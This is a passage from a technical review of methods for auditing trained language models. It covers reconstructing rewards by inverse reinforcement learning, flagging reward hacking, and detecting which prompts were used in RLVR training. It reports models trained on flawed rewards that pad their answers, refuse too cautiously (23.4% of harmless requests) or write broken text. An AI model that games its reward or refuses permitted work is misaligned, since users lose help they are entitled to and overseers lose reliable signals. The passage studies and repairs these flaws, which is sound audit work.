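Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B models, using five existing reward models as the known training rewards. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in its detailed results 0.89 is the maximum. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. All five reward models score qualities such as helpfulness and safety, so they probably agree on many responses. Comparing each reconstruction with the four rewards not used in that run would show how much of the match is specific to the training reward.

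They then used the reconstructed reward to train new models from the same starting point. The table compares the results with those of two simpler methods that learn directly from the trained model's responses. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

| Model | True reward | Win rate against the original trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
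| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The reconstructed reward recovered 94% of the original gain. Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward network, did slightly better, so the main reason to build such a network is to inspect its features.

The next experiments used rewards with known flaws. One proxy reward diverged from a separate measure of true quality, one favoured long answers, and one encouraged excessive caution. The method flagged 22 features for the length flaw, associated with elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. It flagged 19 for excessive caution, associated with refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

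The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. The proxy reward reached 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules such as response length reached 0.58 to 0.79. Only the feature method used labelled examples of hacking, so a classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

Beigi and colleagues also tried four ways of repairing the models. One of the most effective was further training with a reward that subtracted the flagged features' contribution. It reduced the difference between proxy reward and true quality from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. These repairs are useful, but they could work even if the network had not recovered the original reward, because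 they required only that the features be linked to the bad behaviour.

### Without a reference penalty

Beigi and colleagues include a penalty for diverging from the base model in the objective for the original models, but they don't give its coefficient. For the repair runs, which penalized divergence from the flawed model instead, they give a starting coefficient of 0.1. They also test a coefficient of 0.02 as a remedy for hacking, which suggests that the hacked models had a weaker penalty or none. None of the experiments involved a reasoning model trained with a verifier, so they don't show how well the method would work on a DAPO model.

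An ideal network would return the log-ratio for any pair of models. If training had only sharpened the base model, the network would give the highest score to the base model's most common answer, even if it was wrong. In the earlier example, where a model trained on random rewards came to write more Python, the network would score responses with code 2.46 higher than the rest. The feature analysis might then correctly identify a preference for Python, although no reward had favoured it.

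Training a new model on the reconstructed reward can't expose this problem. If the reward is log(p/q) and β is 1, the tilted posterior is

q(y) · exp(log[p(y)/q(y)]) = p(y)

The result is the trained model, whatever process produced it. Reproducing that model is therefore evidence that the network estimated the log-ratio well, but it would work equally well if the model had been trained on a random signal. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) goes further, extracting a token-level reward from a model that had only supervised fine-tuning and using it for reinforcement learning.

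Beigi and colleagues say they aim for a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, and they don't claim to recover the exact training reward. Reporting a preference for Python would meet that aim, but an auditor who wants to know what the developer rewarded needs more evidence.

The choice of responses can also determine which reward is learned. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues reconstructed rewards from models trained to avoid toxic language. They wrote the training objective without a reference penalty, so their work may be relevant to DAPO. But in their introductory demonstration, they paired the trained model's non-toxic outputs with the earlier model's toxic ones. A network trained on such pairs would learn to penalise toxicity whatever the training reward had been. In their larger experiments, the reconstructed rewards classified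 toxic text slightly better than the true reward did, so accuracy on toxicity labels doesn't measure how closely two rewards match.

### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using PPO with a penalty for diverging from the base model. For each prompt, they collected one response from the base model and one from the trained model, and treated the trained model's response as preferred. They gave extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the reconstructed reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. A second part of the reward network learned corrections from these pairs.

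They identified failures either from the network's own scores or with the help of toxicity labels. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model with one of their two training losses. AUROC measures how well the reconstructed reward classifies responses, and the last column gives the reconstructed reward's distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and offset.

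| Method | AUROC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures from the network's scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failures from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

With one loss, the best classifier was the furthest from the true reward. The paper's text describes the version without labels as the closest, but its results contradict this. With the other loss, using failures identified from the network's scores raised AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.898 and increased the distance from 0.686 to 0.850, while the version with toxicity labels was best on both measures. A reconstruction can therefore classify better while matching the original reward less closely. When the researchers trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, the failure-aware reward lowered toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard reconstruction and 4% for the true reward.

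The distance may be greater partly because some pairs counted as failures are scored correctly. In the three-response example with β = 1, the trained model writes W 27% of the time and the base model writes a correct response half the time, so the trained model's response is worse in 13% of pairs. Forcing the reward model to score those responses higher moves it away from the true reward. Toxicity labels can reduce this problem, but they also provide information about the reward that an auditor is trying to discover.

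Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on failures leave fewer possible rewards, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the true reward is among those that remain.

### Many rewards for the same policy

More data cannot remove all of the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses what can be inferred about a reward from a policy, under different assumptions about how the two are related. One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scaled values. If it holds, the policy determines the reward closely enough to rank all policies correctly in the same environment. This guarantee still holds if the assumed scale factor is wrong, but not if the assumption is wrong in any other way.

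The assumption also can't be tested by examining the policy. Skalse and Abate show that any policy giving every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The same is true relative to a base model, because log(p/q) is always such a reward. Since softmax gives every token a positive probability, comparing a base model with a trained one could never disprove the relationship that *IR³* assumes.

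If training had no penalty and reached an optimum, the evidence is much weaker. If the policy has collapsed on A, the feasible set includes a reward for any correct answer, a reward for A alone, and a reward that is the same for every response. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods choose an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They recommend making the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. An auditor could similarly report only conclusions that hold for every reward in the set, such as that no response earned more than A.

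Small differences between policies can also correspond to large differences between rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for a broad class of assumptions about behaviour in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, if the base model assigns equal probability to two responses and β = 1, rewards of 1.01 and 1.00 give them probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%. Swapping the rewards swaps the probabilities, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The proof concerns the worst case and is less worrying for large log-ratios, although those can still reflect something other than reward.

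In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address the uncertainty by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. Their models were also trained with a reference penalty. The estimate narrowed as they added data in five rounds. A new model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxicity by producing repetitive and broken text, while rewards from later rounds worked about as well as the true one. The distribution is a useful warning against relying on too little data, but it covers only uncertainty within the assumed relationship between reward and behaviour. If that relationship is wrong, more samples can still make an auditor more confident.

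Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If the process that turns a reward into behaviour is unknown, any reward can explain any policy. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because maximising a reward produces the same behaviour as minimising its negative, and the two explanations are about equally complex.

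For a language model, that process is the training recipe, which a developer can disclose. An auditor with the code, prompts and base model could rerun training with several candidate rewards and rule out those that don't reproduce the released model's log-ratios.

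## Finding which prompts were used in training

A training objective consists of a verifier and the set of prompts it was applied to. The same rule for checking boxed answers produces different models depending on whether the prompts are olympiad problems or school arithmetic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for the prompts with a method called Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), which compares the trained model with the base model on one candidate prompt at a time. DIBA works well on prompts that the model was still learning, but hardly at all on prompts it could already solve. Recovering the overall mix of tasks is harder, because training on some prompts changes a model's behaviour on many others.

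### Why tests for memorised text fail

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Most tests measure whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of specific strings, so the model usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on similar text that wasn't in the training data. One common test uses the average loss, and another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens.

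These tests have little to detect after RLVR. The model writes its own solutions and the verifier checks only the final answer, so training never raises the probability of the prompt or of a reference solution. It does reinforce solutions the model wrote during training, but an outside auditor doesn't have them. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied three likelihood tests to the responses of two models they had trained on known prompts. The average AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.53, about what guessing would give.

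### What DIBA measures

DIBA samples eight responses to each prompt from both models. Liu and colleagues chose its features by looking at GRPO's update, which weights each token's gradient by

advantage + β · (q/p − 1)

where p is the token's probability under the current policy and q its probability under the reference policy. The advantage depends on the verifier, so the model may succeed more often on a prompt after training on it. The second term comes from the reference penalty, and led Liu and colleagues to look for drift away from the base model as well. DAPO has no such term. For DAPO models, they write, divergence is better seen as an empirical measure of how far the policy has shifted. The same is largely true of GRPO, because the penalty opposes drift and doesn't cause it.

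Two of the features are the base model's and the trained model's success rates on the prompt. A third, KL drift, is the average of q/p − 1 − log(q/p) over the tokens of the trained model's responses, where p is now the trained model's probability of each token and q is the base model's. The fourth is the mean log-ratio of those responses.

When the responses are samples from the trained policy, KL drift estimates KL divergence per token, and the mean log-ratio estimates it per response. The two can still differ considerably in a small sample, because positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel when added, while drift is never negative and so accumulates. For example, a token whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9 has a log-ratio of +0.41 and a drift of 0.07, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 has a log-ratio of −0.69 and a drift of 0.31.

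The last feature divides each response's log-ratio by its size in bytes after compression with zlib. This corrects for length, but repeated text adds little to the compressed size, so a repetitive response scores higher than a varied one of the same length and log-ratio. For example, a response with a log-ratio of 60 scores 0.1 if it compresses to 600 bytes and 0.2 if it compresses to 300.

A classifier trained on prompts whose membership is already known combines the features into one score. In the main experiments, those prompts come from the same source as the prompts being tested. Few real auditors would have such labels, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what an audit would achieve.

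### Results after 60 epochs

Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO and DAPO for 60 passes (epochs) through the training prompts. Both the training prompts and the unused prompts came from the test split of MATH, so a difference in source can't explain the results. The table gives AUROCs. Its first row shows the best of 13 variants of older tests, some of which scored the trained model's own responses.

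| Test and prompts | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older test, all prompts | 0.588 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 0.645 |
| DIBA, all prompts | 0.713 | 0.835 | 0.749 | 0.819 |
| DIBA, prompts being learned | 0.765 | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.937 |
| DIBA, prompts never solved | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| DIBA, prompts already mastered | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

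A prompt counts as mastered if every sampled response was correct both before and after training, and as never solved if every one was wrong. Mastered prompts leave little evidence of having been used in training because equal rewards produce zero advantages, and DAPO's dynamic sampling discards any prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. DIBA still did better than guessing on never-solved prompts under GRPO, but only barely under DAPO. This may be because GRPO's reference penalty acts on a prompt even when all the advantages are zero. These groups contain only about 70 to 110 prompts, though, so chance may account for some of the difference.

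The higher overall scores under DAPO don't show that removing the penalty makes prompts easier to detect, because the DAPO runs also allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, instead of GRPO's 2,048, and made 16 updates per batch instead of one. When Liu and colleagues strengthened GRPO's penalty, detection hardly changed, except in one case where the model almost stopped learning.

Overfitting seems more important. DIBA performed close to chance early in training, and its AUROC rose as the model's success rate on training prompts moved further above its rate on unused ones. That gap has a lot of time to grow over sixty epochs.

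### Few false accusations

An auditor who wants to accuse a developer of using private prompts needs a very low false-positive rate. With a threshold meant to flag at most 0.1% of unused prompts, DIBA detected 7% to 15% of the training prompts, while none of the older tests detected more than 1.6%. The test set had only 508 prompts, so 0.1% is less than one prompt. The threshold therefore allows no false positives, and a single odd prompt could change these figures considerably.

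The trained model's success rate was the best single feature for ranking prompts overall, but on its own it found no training prompts at this threshold. KL drift was the best single feature at that threshold, and Liu and colleagues attribute DIBA's precision to the drift features. In their ablation, however, most of the signal came from comparing success rates before and after training. All the features together found 15.4% of the training prompts, and the two success rates found 11.4% without KL drift or either version of the log-ratio. Removing the base model's success rate as well reduced the figure to zero.

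The direction of the drift wasn't consistent either. In three of the four models, the training prompts that DIBA identified most confidently had unusually high drift and log-ratios, but in the 3-billion-parameter DAPO model both were unusually low. An auditor therefore can't assume that a large log-ratio means a prompt was in the training set.

### Transfer and easy prompts

An auditor without labelled prompts could train a stand-in model on known prompts and fit the classifier to that model. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers transferred fairly well between the two model sizes when the algorithm was the same, but much less well between GRPO and DAPO, particularly at low false-positive rates. This is a problem because developers often don't publish their training recipe.

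The choice of prompts for the stand-in also matters. Classifiers trained on a dataset with subtle differences between used and unused prompts still worked where the differences were obvious, but those trained on obvious differences were much less reliable where the differences were subtle. This comparison used very few training runs, so it is only suggestive. In further tests with labelled data, DIBA's AUROC was about 0.7 for instruction following, tool use and geometry problems with images.

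DIBA's false positives were mostly easy prompts. The base model already did well on them, and training on other prompts made it do slightly better. Their success rates therefore looked like those of training prompts, and their modest drift wasn't enough for DIBA to rule them out.

### Likelihoods after one or two passes

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, report a result that at first seems to contradict DIBA. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 mathematics problems, including 64 from Math-500, and then tried to distinguish those 64 from another 64 they had held out. The loss on the reference solutions gave an AUROC of 0.491 before training and 0.494 after two passes of GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.661 after one pass and 0.908 after two. Prompts that the model had already mastered can't explain the near-chance AUROC after GRPO, because the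 researchers chose problems that the base model solved in some of its 32 attempts but not all.

Dai and colleagues scored a fixed solution that the reward never used, whereas DIBA scores what the models write. When Liu and colleagues scored reference answers by loss, they also got AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. Dai and colleagues trained for only two passes, compared with 60 in the DIBA study, and DIBA did badly early in training too.

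In the newer study, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. This is weak evidence that accuracy can help identify training problems, because the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. Still, DIBA's success features would pick up this kind of change.

The loss on the reference solutions also rose by 0.56 nats, and by nearly the same amount for both sets of problems. Reinforcement learning had made these correct solutions less likely, presumably because the model's style was moving away from theirs. An auditor who read the solutions' log-ratios as rewards would conclude that training had penalized correct answers.

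### Tests on released reasoning models

Some tests need only the trained model. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample 32 responses to a prompt and measure the character edit distance from each one to its nearest neighbour, relative to length. They then average the ten smallest distances. A low average suggests that the model has converged on a few ways of answering, which tends to happen with prompts used in training.

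The AUROC was 0.72 for DAPO-Qwen-32B and 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero. For NVIDIA's first ProRL model, it was 0.80 on mathematics and 0.69 on code. These models are among the most relevant for an auditor, but their scores may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty. The training prompts came from each model's dataset, while the unused ones came from other sources, including benchmarks such as AIME, and harder problems may get more varied answers whether or not a model trained on them. Running the test on the base models would show how much of the score comes from difficulty. In more controlled tests on logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

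Tao and colleagues use a different probe, Self-Critique, in which they ask the model for a second solution that differs from its first. If the pattern of entropy along the two solutions is very similar, the prompt was probably in training. The average AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.64 on their two models. However, a detector that works on one laboratory's training runs may not work on another's. When Zhang and colleagues applied Self-Critique to models they trained on the same kinds of puzzle, it did much worse. On one puzzle type, the AUROC fell from 0.67 for both models to 0.49 and 0.43.

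*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activations instead. It removes key information from a question and measures whether the activations change more than they do for similar questions. The AUROC was 0.80 for one model, 0.63 for another and 0.54 for an Olmo model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its pretrained version. With only 30 training problems and 30 others per model, neither lower score is clearly better than guessing.

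### From single prompts to the task mixture

An auditor may care less about particular prompts than about how much of the training was mathematics, code or tool use. To estimate this, the auditor could collect prompts from each domain and compare the average change in success and the average drift. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would make even a weak effect detectable. Some generalisation within a domain helps here, because the auditor can use new coding problems to detect training on coding without having the originals.

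Improvement is a less reliable sign of which prompts were used in training when it spreads from one domain to another. It can spread even between separate prompts. In one of Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, success rose by 0.27 on training prompts and by 0.13 on unused ones. Zhang and colleagues counted recurring three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning in a model's answers. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose 69% as much on unseen prompts as on training prompts. When Shi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics alone, its score on common-sense questions also rose, so an auditor comparing domains could easily conclude that they had trained it on such questions.

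Drift also depends on response length and on how uncertain the base model was, so a domain with long, open-ended answers could show more drift than one with far more training prompts.

Even a perfect measurement might recover a different mixture from the one in the developer's dataset. Suppose a DAPO dataset contains equal numbers of problems that the model solves half the time and problems that it solves 1% of the time. With groups of 16, DAPO discards about 85% of the groups from the harder problems, so those problems supply only 13% of the groups that update the model. That share would change as the model improved.

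### Reading the mixture from the weights

Developers who release both models also release the difference between their weights, and several methods try to infer the training data from it. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the proportions of a known set of domains:

1. They create 15 intermediate models by interpolating between the base weights and the trained weights.
2. At each one, they compute the gradient for sample texts from every domain and measure how well a training step on that text would point towards the final weights.
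3. They average the results by domain and convert them into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small network that has learned from models with known mixtures.

They tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two small and old language models. The table gives the average absolute error in each domain's share.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Count individually detected examples | 0.063 | 0.141 |
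| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, learned from known mixtures | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The results for BERT are good, but an error of ten percentage points is large when there are only a few domains. The "domains" were also classes within a single dataset, such as news topics or star ratings, and all the training was supervised. Huang and colleagues leave open whether interpolation would work for large models trained in several stages.

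*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches public text for passages whose combined gradient points along the weight difference. For a news classifier, the researchers selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had the trained model label them. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the selected text lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 reached with the real data. But on a measure of distance between datasets, the selected text was barely closer to the real data than random text was (1.329 against 1.331). The selected text had much the same effect in training, so the method could help someone reproduce a model, but it doesn't identify the data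 the developer used.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, don't need a candidate dataset. They find the singular vectors of the weight difference, the directions that account for most of the change, and look for text that activates them strongly. In instruction-tuned OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, this revealed a focus on solving math problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The method can suggest that a kind of task was in training, but a direction's strength doesn't measure the task's share of the training.

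Morris and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, tested their method only on supervised training. Weights follow straighter paths in RLVR than in supervised training, which might help WARP because interpolated models may be closer to the real intermediate ones. The gradients would be harder to obtain, however. An auditor can compute a supervised gradient directly from a text, but for RLVR would have to sample responses at each interpolated model, score them with a guessed verifier and compute the advantages. A poor match could then mean either that the developer hadn't used those prompts or that the guessed verifier was wrong.
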